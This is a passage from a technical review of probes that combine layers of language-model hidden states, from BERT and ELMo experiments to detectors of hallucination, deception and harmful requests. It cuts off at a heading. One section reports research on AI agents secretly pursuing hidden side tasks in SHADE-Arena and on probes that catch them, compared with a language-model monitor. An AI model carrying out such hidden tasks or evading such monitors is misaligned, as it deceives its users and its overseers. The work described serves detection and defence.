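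Because "cat" leaves out the middle layers, it is closer to a top-layer baseline with the word embeddings added than to a test of concatenation. Tenney and colleagues attribute the gain to relevant information in the intermediate layers. The results fit that explanation, but they didn't include a middle layer on its own in this comparison.

Probe size does not explain the gain, since "mix" did better than "cat" with an input half as wide. "Mix" scored higher on 25 of the 30 combinations of task and network. "Cat" scored higher on the other five by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is within the confidence intervals that Tenney and colleagues report. The largest gain with a narrow interval was in phrase labelling with BERT-large, where F1 rose from 80.1 to 87.0. The average gain for BERT-large is 3.1 points, or 2.6 without a small set of hard pronoun problems that has a confidence interval of about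 ±6.

BERT-large scored below BERT-base with "cat" but a point above it with "mix". A researcher who relied on the top layer would have wrongly concluded that the larger network encodes slightly less about sentence structure, because its top layer is a worse source of that information.

### Frozen features for entity recognition

In the paper that introduced BERT, Devlin and colleagues ran a small test of layer combinations on named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in news text. They froze BERT-base, extracted hidden states from one or more layers, and trained a two-layer recurrent network on them. Each score is an average over five random restarts.

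Yang (2019), in *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation*, repeated the design on the task of splitting Chinese text, which is written without spaces, into words. Yang put the same kind of recurrent network on top of a Chinese BERT-base and used two standard datasets, MSR and PKU. Yang added the layers without weights, whereas Devlin and colleagues used weighted sums. All scores in the table are F1.

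| Input to the recurrent network | Entity recognition | Segmentation, MSR | Segmentation, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 91.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Top layer | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| Second-to-top layer | 95.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Sum of the top four layers | 95.9 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| Top four layers joined | 96.1 | 96.7 | 94.9 |
| Sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 | 96.9 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.4 | 98.4 | 96.5 |

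On entity recognition, joining the top four layers gained 1.2 points over the top layer, but using the second-to-top layer alone gained 0.7. The sum of all 12 layers scored slightly below the second-to-top layer. Combining layers helped more clearly on segmentation, where the sum of all 12 layers beat the second-to-top layer by 1.4 points on MSR and 0.8 on PKU.

Neither experiment probed layers 1 to 10 individually, so we don't know how well the best single layer would have done. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest it would have narrowed the gap on entity recognition. With linear probes on the same news corpus, BERT-base scored 80.6 at the top layer, 82.4 at layer 11 and 82.7 at layer 9, while the scalar mix scored 82.4. These scores are much lower than those in the two experiments because the probes had no recurrent network on top.

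Joining the top four layers gives a classifier more freedom than summing them, but the difference in scores was also small. Joining scored 0.2 points higher on entity recognition, 0.1 higher on MSR and the same on PKU. Among these studies, only Kulmizev and colleagues joined all the layers. In their parsers, a weighted sum beat both the joined layers and the top layer.

Comparing only against the top layer can greatly exaggerate the gain from combining layers, as one of Yang's results shows. Yang also tried a conditional random field as the final classifier, which scores a whole sequence of labels together instead of one label at a time. On PKU it scored 82.4 with the top layer and 95.2 with the sum of all layers, an apparent gain of 12.8 points. With the second-to-top layer it scored 94.6, which reduces the gain to 0.6. Yang attributes the low top-layer score to the small training set, but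 the same classifier scored 91.9 on the same data using only layer 0, so a failed training run seems at least as likely.

### The mix against every single layer

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. For each of six networks, they trained a separate linear probe on every layer and another on a scalar mix of the layers. Some of their tasks use two datasets, which gives 21 scores per network. They trained all the probes the same way, with a learning rate of 0.001, at most 50 passes through the data, and early stopping after 3 passes without improvement.

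The mix beats the highest-scoring single layer in 76 of the 126 comparisons, ties in one and loses in 49. The table breaks this down by network, and its last two columns average the difference over the 21 scores. These averages are rough because the tasks use different measures, though all have a maximum of 100.

| Network | Hidden states per token | Mix against best layer: wins, ties, losses | Average gain over best layer | Average gain over top layer |
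|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, 2 recurrent layers | 3 | 7, 1, 13 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| ELMo, 4 recurrent layers | 5 | 7, 0, 14 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| ELMo, 6 transformer layers | 7 | 15, 0, 6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT | 13 | 19, 0, 2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| BERT-base | 13 | 14, 0, 7 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| BERT-large | 25 | 14, 0, 7 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The mix still beats the top layer in 124 of 126 cases. The gain is largest for BERT-large, whose top layer does poorly on most of these tasks. For example, a probe on layer 24 tags parts of speech in newspaper text with 92.6% accuracy, while probes on layers 13 to 15 all reach about 96.7%. This agrees with the edge probing results, where BERT-large gained most from the middle layers.

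Whether a mix of layers beats the best single layer depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues explain that ELMo's first recurrent layer is consistently the most useful, while the transformers have no such layer. Results from three ELMo versions with the same training data but different architectures support this. The mix won 15 of 21 comparisons on the transformer version and 7 on each recurrent version.

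In both versions of BERT, the mix beats the best single layer on more tasks than it loses, but the average gain is about zero because the wins are small and a few of the losses are large. BERT-large's biggest loss is on classifying the function of a preposition, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time, where the mix scored 87.06 and layer 16 scored 90.13. Every score on this task is a multiple of 1/456, so the test set probably contains 456 prepositions, and the gap is 14 of them. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Layer 17 scored the same as the mix.

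The count is biased towards the single layer, because the "best layer" is the one with the highest reported score, chosen after the fact. With 25 layers to choose from, some of its lead will be luck. If five layers were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would exceed their true level by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Scores from neighbouring layers on the same test set are far from independent, so the real bias is smaller. A researcher who picked the layer on validation data would get a slightly lower score than the table implies, and the mix would look correspondingly better.

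A second way to lower the baseline is to use the same layer for every task. The best fixed layer is layer 9 for BERT-base, which averages 0.2 points below the mix, and layer 16 for BERT-large, which averages 0.6 points below. Nearly half of the BERT-large shortfall comes from coreference, where layer 16 scores 75.2 and the mix scores 81.2. Coreference information in BERT-large is easiest to read around layer 21, while most of the other tasks peak between layers 13 and 19. So the mix gains most over a fixed layer when a researcher has many tasks whose best layers differ.

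Some of the losses need a different explanation, because a scalar mix can imitate any single layer almost exactly by giving it nearly all the weight. On identifying the parts of a coordinated phrase ("apples and pears"), the mix of the four-layer ELMo scored 28.4, while its first recurrent layer alone scored 36.4. This eight-point gap must come from how the probe trained or generalised. Training may have stopped before the weights had moved far from equal, which would also help explain why the weighted sum of all 12 BERT layers did worse on entity recognition than the weighted sum of the top four. For all four transformers, the mix also scored below the best single layer on this coordination task and on one of the two preposition tasks. Both tasks use restricted sets of examples, so their probes may have had few training steps.

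The mix still has a practical advantage because it takes one training run, while searching for the best single layer of BERT-large takes 25. This matters little for linear probes, which train quickly, but more for larger classifiers. All six networks in this comparison date from 2018 and the deepest has 24 layers, so the margins may differ in today's much larger language models.

### Why the gain over the best layer is small

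Averaging noisy readings helps less when the noise is shared. Suppose that each of $K$ layers gives the same correct reading plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in any two layers has correlation $\rho$. The noise in their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging five layers cuts the noise variance to a fifth if the noise is independent across layers ($\rho = 0$). But each transformer layer starts from the output of the one below, so neighbouring layers share much of their noise. With $\rho = 0.9$, averaging five layers leaves 92% of the variance. This would raise a yes-or-no probe's accuracy from 95.0% to about 95.7% if the noise is normally distributed. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the other four layers are as good as the best one.

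Larger gains require layers that hold different information. Liu and colleagues trained copies of ELMo's architecture from scratch on a much smaller set of newspaper text, each on a different task. Eleven copies learned supervised tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. In all eleven, the mix's average score over the target tasks was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than the best single layer's. The gain was largest in the network trained on coordinated phrases, where layers 0, 1 and 2 scored 50.2, 49.9 and 48.4 and the mix scored 56.9. The recurrent layers had specialised in a narrow task, while layer 0 still identified the word, so each held information that the others lacked.

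A twelfth copy, trained like ELMo to predict neighbouring words, scored 66.5 both with its layers mixed and with layer 0 alone. So the original ELMo gains little from mixing because one of its layers already does well on nearly every task, not because recurrent networks gain less in general.

Adding layers can improve a probe's score even when their weights are random. In an untrained copy of ELMo, layer 0 scored 52.1, the two recurrent layers scored about 39, and the mix scored 54.4. Random recurrent weights still pass some information about nearby words to each token, and the probe can use it alongside the word's own vector. A gain from adding layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers learned anything useful, unless the researcher also runs the comparison on an untrained network.

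### Learned weights or a plain average?

In Peters and colleagues' ablation, a near-average of the layers accounted for more than half of the gain over the top layer on question answering and semantic role labeling, and for half of it on entailment. Learning the weights added another 0.2 points on each task. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gain appeared on all three tasks, but 0.2 points is about as large as the variation between training runs on entailment.

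Simple ways of combining layers did well elsewhere too. In Yang's experiments, the unweighted sum of all 12 layers was the best frozen input on both datasets and with both classifiers. A sum differs from an average only in scale, so none of the gain came from learned weights. *FLERT* (2020), a study of named-entity recognition, has two options for frozen features, the mean of all layers and the top four layers concatenated, and neither uses learned layer weights.

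None of these experiments compares a plain average with every single layer. Liu and colleagues tested each layer and the learned mix but no average, while Peters and colleagues compared the near-average with the top layer only. A learned weighting could matter more in a network like BERT-large, where an equal average includes several weak layers at the top and bottom. The evidence from ELMo suggests, though, that most of the benefit comes from having the other layers available and that the exact weights make little difference to accuracy.

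## Does it help probes for hallucination, deception or harmful requests?

In detectors for large language models, as on language tasks, a probe that combines layers is usually about as accurate as a probe on the best single layer. The most closely controlled study found a gain of 0.002 AUROC over the best layer. The main benefit is that the researcher doesn't have to know which layer is best. Combining layers hasn't reliably made detectors work on new kinds of data, where most lose far more accuracy than a better choice of layers could recover. One study of deception found larger gains on some tests, but its best probes also used more of the text.

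### Why a detector might need several layers

The best layer for a probe changes with the data as well as with the model, which matters because a detector has to work on text that its developers haven't seen. Lee and colleagues found that the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B moved from 14 on one collection of true and false answers to 12 and 13 on two others. In Mistral-7B it moved from 16 to 14, while in Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at 18. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict a false answer before the model starts to write it. It compares probes at five depths and also reports that the best depth varied by model and task.

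A poor choice of layer hurts a probe's performance. A logistic probe's average score over the three models and three collections was 0.952 on the best layer, 0.941 on the middle layer, 0.934 three quarters of the way up and 0.910 a quarter of the way up. Being off by one or two layers matters much less, because neighbouring layers score almost the same. Reading a band of layers therefore protects against choosing a layer from the wrong part of the network, but offers little to developers who have already picked a layer on similar data.

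### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues designed LayerMix to match the best layer without knowing it in advance. It uses only the labelled training data, in three steps:

1. Split the training examples into five folds. For each layer, train an L2-regularised logistic probe on four folds, measure its AUROC on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. The layer's score is the average of the five AUROCs.
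2. Keep the $K$ layers with the highest scores. The default is $K = 5$.
3. Train a new probe on each kept layer, using all the training examples. The detector's output is the plain average of the $K$ predicted probabilities.

For a model with 32 layers, this takes 160 small probes for the scoring and 5 for the detector. Lee and colleagues ran the whole selection within each training set, so the test examples did not influence which layers they kept.

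They tested LayerMix on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and on two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The models read prepared answers, some factual and some hallucinated, and the probes used the hidden state of the last token. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. The "best layer" row gives results for the layer chosen in hindsight, and CLAP is the probe described earlier that runs a small transformer over the layers.

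| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean lead of LayerMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.013 |
| Best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.002 |
| Average of probes on all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.010 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.026 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | – |

A lead of 0.002 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one factual and one hallucinated answer, LayerMix ranks two more pairs correctly than the best layer. The difference was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead over the middle layer is more useful, since a developer might well pick that layer by default. Lee and colleagues estimate that using LayerMix instead of the middle layer removes 15 to 20% of the false alarms when the detector catches 90% of hallucinations.

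They repeated the comparison with the best layer on 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, for 75 combinations of model and dataset. LayerMix scored higher in 64 of them, tied to three decimals in 8 and lost by 0.001 in 3. The average gain was 0.002 and the largest was 0.008. The gain averaged about 0.004 for the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 0.001 for the two with 70 billion.

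Tuning the penalty on the probe's weights improved accuracy more than adding layers did. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger L2 penalty raised the best single layer's score from 0.935 to 0.957, and LayerMix added another 0.003. Comparing a well-regularised combination of layers with a poorly regularised single layer could easily make a gain from the penalty look like a gain from the extra layers.

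Averaging probes from every layer did worse than the best single layer, except on FaithDial, where it scored slightly higher than LayerMix. A probe on three layers joined end to end, taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the model, scored 0.870, well below a probe on any one of the three. Lee and colleagues reused the regularisation penalty that had worked best for one layer. This tends to under-regularise a joined probe, so tuning the penalty separately might have closed some of the gap.

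### Learned weights and attention over layers

LayerMix weights its chosen layers equally. In the master's thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) instead trained probes that learn how much weight to give each layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads a question with an answer and judges whether the answer is true, and the probe predicts whether that judgement is wrong.

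Preiß's probe passes every layer's hidden state through the same small neural network and combines the results with one linear layer, whose weights can favour some layers over others. In the "direct" version, the linear layer receives the network's outputs. In the "cosine" version, it receives only the cosine similarity between each pair of layers' outputs, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

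On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the cosine version reached an F1 of 0.82 and the direct version 0.79. Preiß's own versions of earlier designs scored 0.78 with the last layer, the middle layer or one classifier per layer, and 0.75 with all layers joined. The cosine version's lead is probably overstated, because Preiß picked it as the best of 130 variants using these same scores, while each earlier design had only five variants. The cosine version also did poorly on other language models. Across eight models tested on TruthfulQA, it averaged 0.51 and the direct version 0.63.

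After one training run on HaluEval, Preiß plotted the linear layer's weights, summed for each layer of the language model. The cosine version had its largest weights in the middle layers, while the direct version's weights grew with depth. Preiß notes that both plots fit earlier reports that the middle and later layers hold the most useful information, but warns that they don't prove those layers are useful for detecting hallucinations. The two versions weight the top layers differently, although they used the same model and data and scored within 0.03 of each other. Part of the difference may arise because the cosine version's weights apply to similarities and the direct version's to processed hidden states.

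Attention over the layers has given gains of a similar size. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) tested this method, CLAP, on five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and three question-answering tasks, this time on answers the models wrote themselves. When each model always chose its most likely next token, CLAP beat the better of two last-layer probes by 0.1 to 1.6 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). On answers sampled more randomly, with similar answers added to the training data, it led by 0 to 2.0 points. For Gemma-2B, a linear probe on a single attention head did slightly better than CLAP.

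The last layer is a weak baseline, as LayerMix's results show. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran CLAP's official code on their own hidden states. CLAP scored about 0.01 above the last layer but 0.024 below the best layer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLAP, because CLAP is designed for answers that the model generates and it trained on fewer examples than the other probes, with three folds instead of five.

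*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) directly compares combined layers with the best single layer on a related task. Its probe predicts whether five retrieved documents are sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. The aim is to stop the model answering without good evidence. The table shows validation accuracy for three of the paper's models.

| Probe | Granite-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
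|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer, linear | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Top three layers | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All layers | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Best layer, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The validation set has about 700 examples, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance. The only clear gain is on OLMo-2-1B, the smallest of the three models, and a non-linear probe on one layer improved even more on that model. The linear probe seems to have been too weak for this model's hidden states, and adding layers was one way to make it stronger.

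The clearest gain from using all layers instead of the best single one comes from probes on attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every other token. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports that probes on features of these maps from all layers beat the best per-layer probe for every language model tested. Each layer computes its own map, whereas a hidden state carries over most of the one below it. Attention features may therefore repeat less from layer to layer, so combining layers would add more information.

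### Detectors on new data

A main hope for combined probes is that they will keep working when the data change. Preiß tested this by training each probe on one of three benchmarks and testing it on all three. The third benchmark, ReFact, pairs each of 1,001 science answers with a version in which the benchmark's developers inserted errors. The table shows average F1.

| Probe | Benchmark used for training | Other two benchmarks |
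|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, cosine version | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Learned weights, direct version | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Last layer | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Middle layer | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| One classifier per layer | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| All layers joined | 0.58 | 0.41 |

On familiar data, the learned weights gained 3 or 4 points of F1 over the last layer. On new data, they gained nothing over either single layer. Preiß also tested reversing the language model's verdict whenever the probe flagged it as wrong. This raised the accuracy of the verdicts by almost 20 percentage points when the probes were trained and tested on HaluEval, but lowered it on benchmarks that the probes hadn't seen in training. These averages leave out runs that failed on the validation data, including nine of the ten that trained on ReFact with each learned-weight version.

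Preiß then tried to make the layer weights transfer between benchmarks by training on one benchmark and continuing on a second. In half of these experiments, the linear layer's weights stayed frozen during the second stage. Averaged over both versions and all three benchmarks, F1 was 0.53 in the original runs, 0.51 with the extra training and 0.52 with the extra training and frozen weights. The direct version improved from 0.53 to 0.55, and its F1 outside the final training benchmark rose from 0.43 to 0.47. But that last figure covers two benchmarks, one of which was used in the first stage, so the gain may come from what the probe learned there. Freezing changed the averages by 0.02 at most, which suggests that the exact layer weights had little effect on accuracy.

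Results from Lee and colleagues suggest why a better mix of layers doesn't fix poor transfer between datasets. They measured the direction from the average factual hidden state to the average hallucinated one. Detection fell to chance when they removed this direction, so the detectors depend on it. Directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that had different question categories. A detector trained on one dataset therefore uses the wrong direction on another, even if it reads the right layer.

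Probes for Mistral-7B lost much of their accuracy on new datasets, averaging 0.703 after adapting to 500 examples from the new dataset, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start. In a small pilot on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the direction learned from prepared answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues tested single-layer probes and directions, not LayerMix, but averaging five neighbouring probes seems unlikely to help much if each has learned a direction that fits only its training data.

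Suresh and colleagues report a more favourable result. On prompts from outside the training domains, CLAP significantly outperformed probes at individual layers, including layers chosen by several different methods. Attention can change the layer weights for each answer, which fixed weights can't do, so it is a reasonable candidate for handling new data. Preiß's probes had fixed weights and were tested on answers that the model hadn't written, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

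### Deception and harmful requests

The strongest results on data unlike the training data come from deception detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes for false statements mostly on staged conversations where the truth appears earlier in the text. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments in which an AI agent uses tools to do a job while also following instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the hidden states once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference to detect the side task.

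Their four probe designs all read the same six layers. Two are ensembles of per-layer probes, one linear and one non-linear, and the other two are the early-fusion and axial probes described earlier, which process the layers jointly. On the larger models among the nine, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, where both joint probes scored 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the non-linear ensemble and 0.89 for the linear one. The joint probes were also consistently better at detecting answers that a model had changed because of a hint. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often make false statements, all four designs reached at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

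These gains can't be credited to the layers alone, because the joint probes also have far more parameters than the ensembles and read every token in the final user and assistant turns, while the ensembles read one token. Reading more tokens can help a lot. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* reports that attention over the tokens of the prompt beat linear probes by up to 23.1 points of AUROC, far more than any gain from layers in the hallucination studies. A single-layer probe that reads the same tokens as the joint probes would separate the effect of layers from the effect of tokens, but the main comparison of Hollinsworth and colleagues doesn't include one.

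The training data may explain more of the successful transfer than the probe design does. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew their examples from 28 families of conversations and games, and accuracy on SHADE-Arena was still rising with all 153,000 training transcripts. The hallucination detectors that failed on new data had usually been trained on a single benchmark. The best deception probes scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language model that monitored the agent by reading its actions.

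For harmful requests, Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, as a system that joins layers and scores text as it arrives. From their description, the design seems practical to run, but they don't say how much accuracy the extra layers add. The closest direct test is the earlier experiment on indirect prompt injection, in which joining three adjacent layers slightly lowered the mean AUROC. New data seems to be a bigger problem here too, since the probe for malicious requests described at the start failed on other datasets.

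### The cost of using many layers

Storing hidden states takes little space if the probe reads one token per example. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states from all 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers each, take about 0.26 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision. Storing them for all 20,000 HaluEval examples would take about 5 gigabytes, compared with 0.16 gigabytes for one layer. Probes that read whole passages need much more space. Six layers of a model with hidden states of 3,072 numbers take about 37 megabytes per 1,000 tokens, so 153,000 passages of that length would need more than 5 terabytes.

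Joining the layers can also make the probe very large. The 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give 131,072 inputs. Halving the input at each step, as Preiß's other classifiers do, would take 8.6 billion weights in the first step alone, more than the language model has. To avoid running out of memory, Preiß made the deeper versions of this probe shrink the input straight to 4,096 numbers, which still takes about 537 million weights. This probe was the least accurate of the earlier designs on both HaluEval and the average of the three benchmarks.

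Separate probes avoid this growth, though there can still be many of them. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text, trains one classifier for each layer and another for each attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need 1,056 classifiers. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025), which covers the same kind of model, uses only 58 heads and seven layers. Those layers, 13 to 19, form a contiguous block like the ones LayerMix selects, and their individual F1 scores range only from 0.50 to 0.53.

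A combined probe also can't run until the model has computed the highest layer it reads. A detector on a middle layer can flag a risky prompt before the model has finished processing it, whereas a probe on all layers needs the full computation. LayerMix keeps most of the middle-layer detector's advantage, since it typically chose layers between 16 and 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

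## How were mixing weights used to argue that BERT works in stages?

The detectors described so far used layer weights only to improve their scores. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used them as evidence about BERT itself. They trained probes on eight linguistic tasks, compared the layers that each probe relied on, and concluded that BERT identifies parts of speech in its lower layers, then grammatical structure, then coreference in higher layers. Their averages show this order for six of the eight tasks, but their two measures of layer use place the same task in quite different layers, and some individual sentences depart from the order. Later studies found a similar rough order in other versions of BERT, and found that the weights change with the scheme used to label the data.

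### The pipeline and the eight tasks

Language-processing software used to run separate programs in a fixed sequence, known as the "classical pipeline". A tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser used the tags to work out the grammar, and later programs used the parse to find names, assign semantic roles and link words that refer to the same thing. Nobody built this sequence into BERT, which learned mainly by predicting hidden words, so a similar order inside BERT would suggest that the order has some basis in language and not just in engineering habit.

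The eight tasks come from the edge probing suite. Parts of speech, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference appeared in the earlier table of examples. In constituent labelling, the probe predicts the type of phrase that a span forms, such as a verb phrase. In entity labelling, it predicts whether a name refers to a person, an organisation, a place or something else.

The last two tasks are more semantic. Proto-role labelling replaces a single role such as "agent" with a list of properties, for example whether the participant acted deliberately and whether it was aware of what was happening. Relation classification labels the connection between two nouns, such as one causing the other.

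Tenney and colleagues again scored every task with F1. Their main results are for BERT-large, and they repeated the analysis on BERT-base.

### Centre of gravity

The first measure takes one probe per task, trained on a scalar mix of all the layers. After training, Tenney and colleagues extracted the mixing weights $s_\ell$ and interpreted a high weight as evidence that the layer holds more information about the task, an inference that differences in representation norm between layers can undermine. They summarised the weights for each task by their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the mixing weights:

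$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The following made-up results are for one task in a small network with layers 0 to 4. The last two rows belong to the second measure, explained below.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cumulative score | 80 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Differential score | – | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

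The centre of gravity is

$$0(0.1) + 1(0.1) + 2(0.2) + 3(0.4) + 4(0.2) = 2.5$$

although the largest weight is on layer 3. Very different weights can have the same centre. Half the weight on layer 2 and half on layer 3 also gives 2.5, and so does 0.375 on layer 0 with 0.625 on layer 4.

Equal weights always put the centre of gravity in the middle of the network, at 2 in this example and at 12 in BERT-large. A value near 12 could therefore mean that the probe relies on the middle layers or that it has no preference at all. To tell these apart, Tenney and colleagues also report how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

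$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \ln\frac{s_\ell}{1/(L+1)}$$

This is 0 for equal weights and $\ln(L+1)$ when one layer has all the weight. The weights in the example give 0.14, and the maximum for five layers is 1.61, so they are only mildly concentrated.

### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Tenney and colleagues also wanted to estimate the layer at which a label first becomes predictable. Mixing weights can't show this directly, because they are parameters of a single trained probe and don't measure how accurate that probe would be with fewer layers.

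Training a separate probe on each layer doesn't show what each layer adds either, because the information about a span may be spread over several layers. If a probe's score stays the same from layer 10 to layer 11, layer 11 may have added nothing, or it may have added one kind of information and lost another.

Their solution was cumulative scoring. For each task they trained a series of probes $P^{(0)}, P^{(1)}, \dots, P^{(L)}$, where $P^{(\ell)}$ reads a scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$. The first sees only token embeddings and the last sees the whole network. For BERT-large this means 25 probes per task. Each has access to everything the previous one had plus one more layer, and needs only one more mixing parameter, so a larger probe can't account for a gain. The differential score is the gain from adding layer $\ell$:

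$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In the example, the gains are 8, 2, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1(8) + 2(2) + 3(1) + 4(0)}{8 + 2 + 1 + 0} = \frac{15}{11} \approx 1.36$$

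Roughly, this is the average layer at which the probe starts to get an example right, counting only examples that it gets wrong from the token embeddings and right by the top layer. Both sums leave out layer 0 because its score mostly reflects how well the words alone predict the answer. If the 80 points at layer 0 counted as a gain, the result would be 15/91, or 0.16, and almost every task would seem to finish before the first layer.

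The expected layer does not depend on the size of the total gain. Scores of 80, 80.8, 81, 81.1 and 81.1 also give an expected layer of 1.36, although the layers above the embeddings add only 1.1 points in total.

The expected layer is also no longer a true average when a gain is negative. Suppose the top layer in the example lowers the score from 91 to 89. The gains become 8, 2, 1 and −2, and the expected layer falls to 7/9, or 0.78, which is lower than any layer in the sum. Tenney and colleagues saw such drops in the last one or two layers of BERT and attributed them to overfitting, since a new layer can supply distracting features.

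In a deep network, a small drop at the top matters because the formula multiplies it by a large layer number. If a task has gained 10.2 points by layer 23 of BERT-large and its expected layer is 5.0, a drop of 0.2 points at layer 24 would lower the expected layer to about 4.6.

### The order that Tenney and colleagues found

On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The conference poster lists the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The same general order appeared in BERT-base, where each task's weights were at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large, which has twice as many layers.

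The syntactic tasks were also easier to locate in particular layers. Their mixing weights and gains tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while those for the semantic tasks were spread over much of the network. Entity labelling was in between. The probe labelled many entities correctly once it could use layer 1, but much higher layers still added small gains, and the mixing weights were only slightly higher in the upper layers.

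For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the scores rose gradually across nearly all layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or semantic information is harder to locate in general. A third possibility is that short training runs left the mixing weights close to their equal starting values.

Whatever the cause, a near-uniform mix in BERT-large has a centre of gravity close to 12, so this statistic can't be used to place the two tasks in the order. The pipeline claim therefore rests on the other six tasks. It is also specific to BERT. When Tenney and colleagues examined ELMo's mixing weights, the first recurrent layer had the largest weight on every task, so the weights give little evidence of an order. This agrees with the finding of Liu and colleagues that this layer is the most useful one.

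Two later papers dispute that the order in BERT reflects stages of processing. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) argues that the order depends on the context lengths in the test data. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found stronger regularities than layer depth after accounting for token positions, training rounds and random seeds.

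### Why the two measures point to different layers

The two measures agree more closely on the order of the tasks than on the layers. In BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics, and only the difficult cases need the higher layers. In English, for example, a noun just before an active verb usually names the one doing the action, so a probe needs very little context to label "Mary" correctly in "Mary pushed John" but more in "Mary, whom John pushed, fell over." Easy cases dominate the differential scores because they outnumber hard ones in ordinary text.

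They also noticed that where the mixing weights were highly concentrated, the largest weights fell on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. One interpretation is that information about a task accumulates up to that point, so a probe with access to every layer does best by relying on those where that information is most complete.

The design of the measures would produce a gap even without shortcuts. Cumulative scoring credits the first layer that makes a label predictable, and a later layer that holds the same information more clearly is scored only on the improvement it adds. The full mix has no bias towards early layers, because all layers are available from the start of training. In the worked example, layer 3 has the largest mixing weight, 0.4, but a gain of only 1 point.

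So "which layer of BERT does parsing?" has no single answer in these data. The expected layer describes when most examples become easy enough for a probe, and the centre of gravity describes where the mixing weights fall when a probe can use every layer. Tenney and colleagues treat the measures as complementary, partly because the mixing weights come only from the training data and the cumulative scores come from a separate evaluation set. Their agreement about the order is better evidence than either measure alone, but both rely on the same probe design and hidden states, so a flaw in the design could affect both.

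### Sentences that don't follow the order

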